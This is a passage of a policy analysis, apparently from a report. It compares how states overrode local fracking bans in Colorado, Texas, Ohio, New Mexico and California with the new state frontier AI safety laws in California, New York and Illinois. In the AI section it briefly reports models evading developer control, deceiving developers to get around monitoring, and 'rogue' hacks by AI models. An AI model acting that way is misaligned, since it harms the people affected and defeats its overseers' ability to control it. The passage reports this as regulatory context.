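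Keeping fracking under the Safe Drinking Water Act would have added little evidence about air pollution or earthquakes. Oklahoma's disposal wells were subject to the Act throughout the surge in earthquakes, but the Act's injection rules are meant to protect drinking water. Regulators could have followed them fully and still learned nothing about the faults below. Earlier evidence on asthma would have required air monitoring near wells, probably under a different law.

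Disease takes time to appear, and no rule could have removed that delay. The Pittsburgh team needed ten years of diagnoses across eight counties to collect 498 childhood cancers, and about half of those children were born before 2004, too early to have been exposed to fracking in the womb. A government can pause drilling while it waits for such evidence, as New York did, but the evidence has to come from places where drilling continues.

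## How states overrode local fracking bans, and where bans survived

New York could pause drilling and wait for evidence because no higher government stopped it. Towns that wanted to do the same, or to ban fracking permanently, risked being overruled by their states. Courts or legislatures overrode local restrictions in Colorado, Texas, Ohio, New Mexico and California between 2015 and 2023, while the highest courts of New York and Pennsylvania sided with towns. The outcomes depended mostly on the wording of state statutes and constitutions, and hardly at all on evidence about fracking's dangers.

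### Longmont's ban and Fort Collins's pause

In November 2012 voters in Longmont, a city north of Denver, amended their city charter to prohibit fracking, as well as disposing of fracking waste in the city or storing it there in open pits. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, sued before the end of the year. A local oil company and the state's oil and gas commission joined the suit against the city. A trial judge ruled for them in 2014 but left the ban in force during the appeal. The Colorado Supreme Court struck down the ban in May 2016 in *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n*.

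In November 2013, voters in Fort Collins, farther north, approved a milder measure, a five-year pause on fracking and on storing its waste, so that the city could study the effects on health and property values. The city exempted some existing wells whose operators had agreed to limit methane emissions. The same industry group sued, and the court struck down the pause on the same day as Longmont's ban, in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n* (2016).

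Both cities had home rule. Under Colorado's constitution, a home-rule city's ordinance supersedes a conflicting state statute if the subject is purely local. Denver, for example, could require its employees to live in the city despite a state statute on the subject. But if the state also has an interest in the subject, the state statute overrides a conflicting ordinance. To decide how local a matter fracking was, the court weighed the need for uniform rules, the effects outside the city, which level of government had traditionally regulated the subject, and whether the constitution assigned it to either one.

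On uniformity, the court pointed out that underground pools of oil and gas cross city limits. If companies can frack only part of a pool, they might leave oil in the ground, and owners outside the city might gain at the expense of owners inside it. The court had reasoned the same way in 1992, when it struck down Greeley's ban on all drilling within the city.

The court said that Longmont's ban affected people outside the city by raising the cost of production and reducing royalties. It also worried about a "ripple effect", in which other cities would copy Longmont until their bans amounted to a statewide one. This fear was realistic, since in 2013 voters in Lafayette had approved a ban and voters in Broomfield a five-year pause. But it is an odd reason to override a city, because in the laboratory theory governments are supposed to copy policies they like.

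The other two considerations favored neither side. The state had regulated oil since 1915, but cities had long controlled land use, and the constitution did not assign the regulation of fracking to either. The court concluded that fracking was a matter of mixed state and local concern, so home rule would not protect the ban if it conflicted with state law.

The legislature had not expressly barred local rules on oil and gas. The court did not think the legislature had meant to occupy the whole field either, because a 1994 act stated that it did not affect local governments' existing power over land use. The court also rejected the industry's claim that only the state commission could regulate the technical side of drilling. The remaining ground for preemption was operational conflict, which exists in Colorado when a local rule materially impedes or destroys a state interest.

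The court identified the state's interest from its Oil and Gas Conservation Act, which was meant to let each pool produce "up to its maximum efficient rate of production" while preventing waste and protecting health and the environment. The state commission had also written detailed rules on fracking, from the chemicals that companies must disclose to the places where they may dig waste pits. The court took these rules as evidence that the state had a strong interest in regulating fracking uniformly. Longmont's ban made the rules "superfluous", because a company that followed all of them still could not frack there. The court therefore held that the ban conflicted with state law.

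The rules the court cited included Colorado's chemical disclosure rule, which other states had copied. That rule helped defeat the ban, even though it only required companies to publish information and did not limit what they could inject.

Residents who had joined the case wanted a trial on whether companies could frack safely in Longmont and whether the ban had stopped production. The court said the answers would make no difference. In nearly all such cases, a judge compares the state and local rules on paper, not their effects "on the ground". This makes the law quicker to apply, but it means a city cannot save a ban by proving harm. The large Pennsylvania study of birth weights came out nineteen months after the ruling, and under this test it would not have helped Longmont even if it had come out earlier.

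The residents also relied on a clause in the state constitution that guarantees people's right to defend their lives and seek their safety. The court replied that, on this reading, state law could never preempt a local rule said to protect life, property or happiness, and the constitution's separate provision on home rule would be unnecessary.

Fort Collins seemed to have an easier case. It argued that companies could still produce oil without fracking, and that its five-year pause was only a "time-out" for study. The Colorado Supreme Court answered that operators fracked virtually all wells in the state, so the pause disrupted the status quo instead of preserving it. The court also thought five years differed in kind from a brief halt, such as the ten-month pause on new development in Central City's casino district in an earlier case. But it cited with approval a New Jersey case in which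 a federal judge found even a one-year pause on condominium conversions preempted. The court did not say whether a much shorter fracking pause would be lawful.

A ten-month pause in drilling would have given Fort Collins time to review other people's studies, test its groundwater and rewrite its zoning, but not to wait for new evidence on disease, which takes years to gather.

Colorado had tried to avoid such lawsuits. In February 2012 Governor John Hickenlooper complained in an executive order that proving operational conflict was "adversarial, cumbersome, time consuming, and expensive", according to the Congressional Research Service. A task force he appointed decided it could not usefully draw a clear line between state and local authority, and recommended that local governments negotiate agreements with drillers and the state commission. Longmont's voters passed their ban about seven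 months later.

### Denton and House Bill 40

Denton, Texas, lies over the Barnett shale, where companies first produced shale gas on a large scale. In November 2014 it became the first city in Texas to ban fracking. Axios' *Lessons from the fracking fights* reports that nearly 59% of voters supported the ban, including voters in precincts that backed the Republican Greg Abbott for governor. The industry-backed campaign against the ban raised more than $700,000 in a city of about 123,000 people, over ten times what the ban's supporters raised. Two state oil and gas regulators and an industry-funded group suggested, without evidence, that local activists were working with Russia.

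The state's land office and the Texas Oil and Gas Association sued Denton the day after the vote, but the legislature acted before any court ruled. House Bill 40, formally *An Act relating to the exclusive jurisdiction of this state*, passed the House 125 to 20 in April 2015 and the Senate 24 to 7 in May. Abbott, by then governor, signed it that month, and it took effect immediately because both chambers passed it with two-thirds majorities. Denton's council repealed the ban in June.

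The Act begins with a finding that state regulation of oil and gas is "so comprehensive and pervasive that the regulation occupies the field". According to the finding, older statutes had already impliedly preempted local rules, and the Act merely made that preemption express. The bill's opponents said courts had routinely held the opposite, and worried that judges would rely on the finding in lawsuits over existing ordinances.

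The main provision gives the state exclusive jurisdiction over every "oil and gas operation". The definition covers nearly everything from exploration to transport, including fracking, waste disposal and the plugging of old wells. Cities, counties and other local bodies may not ban, limit or otherwise regulate any of it. There is one exception. A city may keep or adopt a rule that meets all four of these conditions:

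- It regulates only activity at or above the surface, such as traffic, noise, lights, emergency response or a reasonable distance from buildings.
- It is "commercially reasonable".
- It does not effectively prohibit an operation by a reasonably prudent operator.
- No other state or federal law preempts it.

A rule is commercially reasonable if it would let a reasonably prudent operator "fully, effectively, and economically exploit, develop, produce, process, and transport oil and gas". This operator is hypothetical, so a company cannot defeat a city's rule requiring sound walls around drilling sites just because it cannot afford them. But the rule fails if the walls cost so much that a competent company would give up on the site. The city's reasons are irrelevant, so a rule meant to prevent cancer has to meet the same standard as a rule about bright lights.

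The Act presumes that a rule is commercially reasonable if it has been in effect for at least five years and drilling has continued under it, unless a challenger shows that the rule is unreasonable. A city trying a new rule gets no such protection. The presumption also covers only one of the four conditions, so an old rule about underground work is still preempted.

Denton's ban would have failed at least three of the conditions, because it prohibited an underground activity that ordinary companies depended on. Rules that set a minimum distance from houses are harder to judge. Opponents pointed out that such rules prohibit drilling inside that distance, and so might count as prohibiting an operation. Supporters answered that no prudent operator would drill in the middle of Main Street. The Act's text favors the supporters, because it lists "reasonable setback requirements" among the rules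 that cities may adopt, but judges still have to decide what distance is reasonable.

In *House Bill 40*, the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil industry, says that cities may adopt commercially reasonable rules for the surface, while the state controls what happens below it. Cities can now neither weaken nor tighten the state's rules for underground work.

### The mineral owners' case and the residents' case

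In Texas, one person may own a piece of land while another owns the oil and gas beneath it and has a right to use the surface to reach them. A fracking ban can therefore leave the mineral owner with property worth very little, even though the owner has done nothing wrong and it is the neighbors who benefit.

Supporters of Texas's House Bill 40 argued that existing law did not reliably compensate mineral owners when a city's rules stopped them from drilling, according to the House Research Organization's *Expressly preempting certain local oil and gas regulations* (2015), an analysis written for Texas legislators. They said that state agencies had engineers and long experience, while cities could write rules that ignored how wells work. They also said that a horizontal well might pass under several cities with contradictory requirements, and that companies sometimes decided not to drill because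 a city might later shut them down. In *House Bill 40* (2015), the Texas Oil and Gas Association complained of a "patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that included bans, duplicate rules and distance requirements that cities had set to prevent drilling.

Opponents answered that people who live with the traffic, noise and pollution should have a say, and that residents could reach a city council more easily than a state agency. They also thought state regulation was weak. Some of the state's fines had not changed in 30 years, and Texas did not require companies to run programs to find and repair leaks. City ordinances filled some of the gaps. Some required companies to bury saltwater pipelines deep enough to protect city infrastructure, and others required them to use ground-shaking trucks instead of explosives to survey the rock. Opponents expected the bill to end both kinds of ordinance.

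City officials were divided over the bill. Officials from Karnes City and Marshall testified for it, as did a council member from Midland, in the state's largest oil region. Officials from Arlington, Dallas, Denton and Fort Worth testified against it.

The mineral owners' property argument is a good reason to compensate them, but less clearly a reason to take power away from cities. Opponents of House Bill 40 said courts could already order a city to pay if its rules amounted to taking someone's minerals. Few cities could afford to buy out a gas field, so a firm duty to compensate owners might have prevented most bans without the bill.

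The argument about expertise is strong for the design of casing and cement, where a city council has little to add, but weaker for how close a well should be to a school. Supporters also said that any effect on property values was temporary, because a drilling rig stays for less than 30 days. But wells produce gas for years, and the later Pittsburgh study linked asthma attacks to wells in that phase. The research on birth weight supports the residents' claim that harm is local, but it is better evidence for a minimum distance from homes than for a citywide ban.

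### Permits in Ohio and rights in New Mexico

Munroe Falls, a small city in northeastern Ohio, regulated drilling but had not banned it. In 2011 Beck Energy got a state permit to drill there, with 67 conditions on matters such as waste, noise and tree trimming. City ordinances passed between 1980 and 1995 also required a local zoning certificate, an $800 fee, a $2,000 deposit and a public hearing. Soon after the company began work, the city ordered it to stop.

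The Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Beck Energy in *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp* (2015). Ohio's constitution gives cities home rule but does not let their regulations conflict with the state's general laws. In 2004 the legislature gave a state agency "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells. Justice Judith French, who wrote the lead opinion, called the dispute a classic licensing conflict. She saw no difference from an earlier case in which the court held that Toledo could not require a city license from a shopkeeper who already had a state license to sell beer.

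Munroe Falls had argued that the state decided how companies drill while the city decided where. French called this distinction "fanciful", but Justice Terrence O'Donnell, who supplied the fourth vote, took it seriously. He explained that in oil and gas law "location" is a technical term for a well's position in relation to property lines, other wells and the pool below. He considered this separate from whether a well suits a residential street, and thought the court had yet to rule on ordinary zoning. The dissenters noted that when Ohio's legislature wanted to override zoning for casinos, foster homes and hazardous waste sites, it had said so explicitly.

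Lower courts still used the ruling against outright bans. Voters in Broadview Heights, near Cleveland, had prohibited new wells as part of a "community bill of rights". An appeals court applied the *Beck Energy* test and held that state law preempted the ban, according to *Local Initiative Power is Limited by the Home Rule Amendment*, a law firm's summary.

Mora County, New Mexico, lost partly on federal grounds. In 2013 it became the first American county to ban all oil and gas extraction. Its ordinance also declared that companies violating the ban would not have the constitutional rights of persons. A subsidiary of Shell with leases in the county sued, and in January 2015 a federal judge struck the ordinance down in *SWEPI v. Mora County*, ruling that a county cannot cancel rights that the U.S. Constitution grants. He also found that a total ban conflicted with state law, although he thought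 New Mexico had left counties some room to regulate the industry.

### Methods and places in California

In 2016, 56% of voters in Monterey County, California, approved Measure Z, which they knew as a fracking ban. It prohibited fracking, the disposal of oilfield wastewater by injection or in ponds, and all new wells in the unincorporated parts of the county. Nobody was fracking there; the local oil is so thick that companies inject steam to make it flow, and they need new wells to keep doing so. Chevron, other companies, royalty owners and a local school district sued. The trial judge found that the measure would end oil production in the county within five years.

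The judge dismissed the challenge to Measure Z's fracking ban because none of the plaintiffs planned to frack, and the higher courts never ruled on the ban. The rest of the case concerned the measure's wastewater and drilling provisions, which a residents' group was left to defend after the county dropped its appeal.

The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023). A 1961 state statute required the state's oil and gas supervisor to let companies use "all methods and practices" that increase production and that the supervisor considers suitable. Justice Martin Jenkins wrote that Measure Z took that decision away from the supervisor. Because the measure conflicted with the statute, state law preempted it.

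The residents said there was no real conflict, because a company could obey both laws by not using the prohibited methods. The court replied that this would be true of almost any local prohibition. A driver can obey both a state speed limit and a lower city limit by keeping to the lower one, yet the court had long ago held that a city may not set a limit below the state's.

The residents also cited a 2013 case in which the court had let cities ban medical marijuana dispensaries even though the state had legalized some medical marijuana activities. Jenkins explained that in that case the state had only removed some of its own penalties and had not put an official in charge of approving dispensaries. The distinction resembles the one between an exemption and preemption in federal law. Cities may still prohibit something the state has stopped prohibiting, unless the state has given one of its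 own officials the power to decide.

Finally, the residents argued that Measure Z was a zoning law. In an earlier case, the court had let a county restrict logging to certain areas because the county was regulating where companies could cut trees, while the state regulated how. The judges agreed that counties might well be able to keep drilling out of particular zones, but they thought Measure Z regulated how companies extracted oil from fields already in production. They expressed no opinion on whether a county could ban oil production through proper zoning.

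The ruling worried other counties. KQED's *Why Is Alameda County Considering Repealing Its Fracking Ban* reports that Alameda County, which had passed the region's first ban, began to consider repealing it.

### Where towns won

Dryden, a rural town in upstate New York, amended its zoning law in 2011 to prohibit all oil and gas drilling. Anschutz, a drilling company with leases there, sued. State law superseded local laws "relating to the regulation" of the oil and gas industry, which seemed to expressly preempt the ban. The company argued that a ban was the most complete form of regulation.

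New York's highest court disagreed in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), which also covered a ban in the town of Middlefield. It read the statute as preempting local control over "the actual operations of oil and gas activities", such as how a company builds a well, but not zoning laws, which determine what activities a town allows. The court expected the legislature to be clear if it wanted to take away a local power as basic as zoning. Two judges dissented because they thought a town that excludes an industry entirely is regulating it.

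The dissenters had a reasonable argument from ordinary English, but the majority's reading fits a common rule that courts should not assume a legislature has taken away local power over land. Colorado's high court had said in 1992 that it would expect such an intention to be "clearly and unequivocally stated". That principle did not help Longmont, because a court can find operational conflict without any statement from the legislature.

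Pennsylvania's high court had made the same distinction between land use and operations in 2009, when it let the borough of Oakmont keep gas wells out of certain residential districts. The legislature responded in 2012 with Act 13, which regulated zoning directly. It required towns to allow some oil and gas facilities in every zoning district, including residential ones, as long as companies kept a minimum distance from buildings.

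Robinson Township and other towns challenged the law under the state constitution. Pennsylvania argued that differences between local zoning laws created expense and uncertainty for the industry. An appeals court found the law irrational because it forced towns to put incompatible uses side by side, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2013 the state supreme court agreed that the zoning provisions were invalid. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on the Environmental Rights Amendment, which gives the people "a right to clean air, pure water" and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources. The fourth relied on due process. In 2017, in a case about state forest land, a majority of the court adopted the three justices' broad reading of the amendment.

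*Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* restored Pennsylvania towns' ordinary zoning powers, which they could use to separate wells from homes. It did not give them a right to ban fracking. Longmont's residents cited the decision in their own case, but the Colorado Supreme Court said it rested on a "relatively rare" provision that Colorado's constitution lacked.

### When legislatures gave power back

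Colorado's environmental groups turned to the ballot after losing in court. Proposition 112, in November 2018, would have required new wells to be at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and some water sources, up from 500 feet for most homes. According to Axios, the industry spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the measure, arguing mainly that it would damage the economy. Voters rejected it by 57% to 43%.

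But in the same election voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of the legislature and elected Jared Polis governor. Polis had filed a brief in the Fort Collins case as a member of Congress. In April 2019 he signed Senate Bill 19-181, which required the state commission to put health and safety first. It also let local governments regulate the location of wells and their surface effects more strictly than the state did, as long as the local rules were necessary and reasonable.

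Axios reports that the law also included industry-backed provisions against "overly restrictive setbacks, delays or de facto bans", so a complete ban like Longmont's would still have faced a serious challenge. But the state commission's later 2,000-foot setback rule gave opponents of drilling most of the distance voters had refused them. Voters may have objected more to writing a fixed distance into law than to strict regulation.

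California's legislature went further and passed a bill reaffirming local governments' authority to ban oil drilling, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, according to Legal Planet's *New Law Reaffirms Local Authority to Ban Oil Drilling* (2024). Dawn Addis, who represented the area in the state assembly, wrote the bill in response to hearing from members of the group behind Measure Z about their defeat, according to Monterey County Now (2024). The state's finance department opposed it (*Department of Finance Bill Analysis*, 2024).

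The new provision, *Cal. Pub. Resources Code § 3106.1*, took effect in January 2025. It lets a local government prohibit oil and gas operations or impose limits that are more protective of health, the climate or the environment than the state's. It applies "notwithstanding any other law", even if the state supervisor has already approved a well. The statute removes the objection that defeated Measure Z, but it cannot take away mineral owners' constitutional right to seek compensation.

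### What separated winners from losers

| Place | Local measure | Legal ground | Result | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longmont, Colorado | Ban on fracking and its waste, 2012 | Operational conflict | City lost, 2016 | More local authority, 2019 |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Five-year pause, 2013 | Operational conflict | City lost, 2016 | More local authority, 2019 |
| Denton, Texas | Fracking ban, 2014 | Express preemption by House Bill 40 | Legislature overrode the ban, 2015 | City repealed the ban, 2015 |
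| Munroe Falls, Ohio | Local drilling permits, 1980–1995 | Conflict with exclusive state permits | City lost, 2015 | Appeals court applied the ruling to a ban elsewhere |
| Mora County, New Mexico | Ban on oil and gas extraction, 2013 | Federal constitutional rights; conflict with state law | County lost, 2015 | |
| Monterey County, California | Ban on wastewater disposal and new wells, 2016 | Conflict with state control of methods | Measure's defenders lost, 2023 | Statute allowing local bans, 2024 |
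| Dryden, New York | Zoning ban on drilling, 2011 | Statute covered operations, not land use | Town won, 2014 | Statewide ban, announced 2014 |
| Robinson Township, Pennsylvania | Zoning powers that Act 13 restricted, 2012 | State constitution | Towns won, 2013 | Court majority adopted broad reading of environmental rights, 2017 |

The Congressional Research Service observed in 2016 that courts in a few states had let local governments regulate where drilling occurs but not how. This distinction explains New York's decision and much of California's, but it is hard to apply. Dryden and Monterey County both prohibited new wells throughout the territory they controlled, yet New York's court treated Dryden's ban as land use regulation, while California's treated Monterey's as a ban on methods. The cases did differ, since Dryden had no established industry and Monterey's measure singled out particular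 techniques. Still, a town that wrote its ban as a zoning law clearly had a better chance than one that named fracking.

In Colorado, the court accepted that cities could regulate land use around wells, but it still struck down the bans. It thought a ban on fracking went beyond regulating land use because operators fracked nearly every well. A West Virginia court went further in a case about Morgantown, holding that state law left no room for local regulation of oil and gas development, according to the Congressional Research Service.

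The wording of the statute mattered more than the distinction between where drilling happens and how it is done, because a legislature can write a law that covers both. New York's statute referred only to regulation of the industry, and the towns won. Texas's statute named the activities a city might want to restrict and listed the few powers cities kept. Ohio's statute fell between the two. It referred to the "location" of wells, and the justices split over what that word meant.

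When a state statute clearly overrides a local rule, only a constitution can protect the rule. Home rule usually wasn't enough, because in most of these states it yields when a local rule conflicts with state law on a statewide matter. Pennsylvania's towns used an unusual environmental right in the state constitution, along with due process, to defeat a statute that would probably have ended the dispute elsewhere.

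Local governments without such protection depended on their state legislatures. Denton's voters approved a fracking ban by a wide margin, but a state law overrode it within about seven months. Voters in Monterey County waited eight years for a state law that let the county do what they had voted for.

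## What state AI safety laws require

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, but three states have: California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The three laws share much of their wording. They mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but let each company decide how safe a model has to be. Colorado instead passed a law on automated decisions about people, then replaced it in May 2026 before the original took effect.

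### How three states arrived at similar laws

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations in their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in an analysis, called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

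New York's legislature started with a stricter bill. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". PYMNTS reports that the bill defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A company could have violated that rule even if it had disclosed everything it knew.

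Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memo, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

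The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the ban on risky deployments. It also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

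Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It follows the California model but adds yearly outside audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Who and what the laws cover

All three laws apply to companies that train frontier models. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. Smaller developers still have to publish basic information about their frontier models and report serious incidents.

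The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
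- Carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time, because the harm has to come from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

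| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
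| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who manage safety risks | None in the act | Staff who manage safety risks; any employee who reports a violation |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
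| State's first summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

### Disclosure duties

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. None of the laws sets a danger threshold or specifies what a company must do when a model crosses one.

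When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally. For internal use, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months.

Companies must report an incident if someone is hurt because a model's weights were stolen or tampered with, if a loss of control hurts someone, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In all three states, a company must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

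Some of the duties go beyond disclosure. A company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must follow its own framework. If it promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can fine it, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. But a company may weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

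Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Drillers on FracFocus, by contrast, could withhold the names of chemicals without giving a justification. But AI companies still don't need an official to approve their redactions before they publish.

New York's law gives regulators more room to act than California's. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements (New York State Senate, 2026).

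California and Illinois also stop their own cities from regulating in this field. SB 53 preempts local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power and expressly overrides home rule. The case for overriding cities is stronger here than it was for drilling, because a frontier model is not a local nuisance that zoning can keep away from houses.

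### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer in the state to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

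The audits check companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was weak. The audits are still useful because, without them, regulators in California and New York must rely largely on what companies and whistleblowers tell them.

### The first year in California

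Only California's law was in force in 2026, and the public can see little of how it is working. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. The state does not have to publish even anonymized totals until 2027.

SB 53 did not cover the first "rogue" hacks by AI models, including one involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called that a mistake. Under the law's definitions, if a model breaks into another company's database but nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, its developer has to report the break-in only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

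In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI as part of that investigation in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

He sued OpenAI on November 15. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit is weak evidence that SB 53 works, because a state can make such accusations under older, generally applicable laws.

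### Too weak or too burdensome

Many critics think the laws are too weak. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. Winshell added in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new safeguards cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

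The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a smaller share for a bigger company.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a first step. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. The report therefore proposes making companies produce evidence first and letting the state verify it. But it also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports,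 so the report reflects the views of people close to the law.

Opponents mainly object to the laws' cost and complexity. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The frameworks themselves are probably a modest burden, because California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. That finding also raises doubts about how much SB 53 changed, although a company that could once abandon its promises quietly now has to explain doing so. The Illinois audits will be a larger new expense.

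### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, education, lending, health care and housing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. One example is software that helps a landlord choose tenants.

Besides requiring disclosure, Colorado's original AI law would have given companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It would also have required risk management programs and annual assessments of each system's impact. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) rank these among the law's most burdensome requirements in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

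Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the state's 2024 AI law since Governor Jared Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

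On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the deadline, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk management programs and the annual assessments. It instead sets requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit delays it. The new law is stricter for some companies because, as Alston & Bird note, it drops an exemption for small businesses that use these systems.

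Colorado's 2024 law had been the clearest case of a state trying something different, but it never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). As a result, the state learned how strongly companies objected to the law but never found out whether it would have reduced discrimination.

### Experiment or convergence

Levi and colleagues describe the three frontier laws as a patchwork, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". The texts support the second description, because the laws use the same thresholds and the same ten subjects for a safety framework, and some of the remaining differences are slight. For example, California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

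In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that state AI laws had not conflicted in the way supporters of preemption feared. At the time, New York's pending bill defined serious harm differently from California's and would have banned some deployments. The March 2026 amendments removed both differences.

A company can obey all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. It would have to report incidents within 72 hours, hire an auditor for Illinois, and register and pay fees in both New York and Illinois. It would also have to file duplicate paperwork with the three states, but no state requires anything that another forbids. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for frontier models, though companies will not have to comply with more than one of these laws until January 2027.

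The states' requirements could still diverge. New York's new office may add reporting requirements, and a California agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered. Connecticut Senate Democratic leaders (2026) want their state to follow the other three in 2027. But all three laws let regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, though Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires outside audits.

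So far, states have copied more than they have experimented. California's law had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed New York's amendments, and for about six months when Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. Neither New York nor Illinois could have known by then whether California's law worked. States likewise copied fracking disclosure rules before anyone had measured their effects.

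The audits are the main new idea being tried, but they will be hard to evaluate. A driller can follow one set of rules in Pennsylvania and another in Ohio, but a developer usually offers the same model in every state. If an Illinois audit leads a company to improve its safety testing, Californians benefit too, so comparing the two states would show no effect.

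## Attempts to displace state AI laws by executive action

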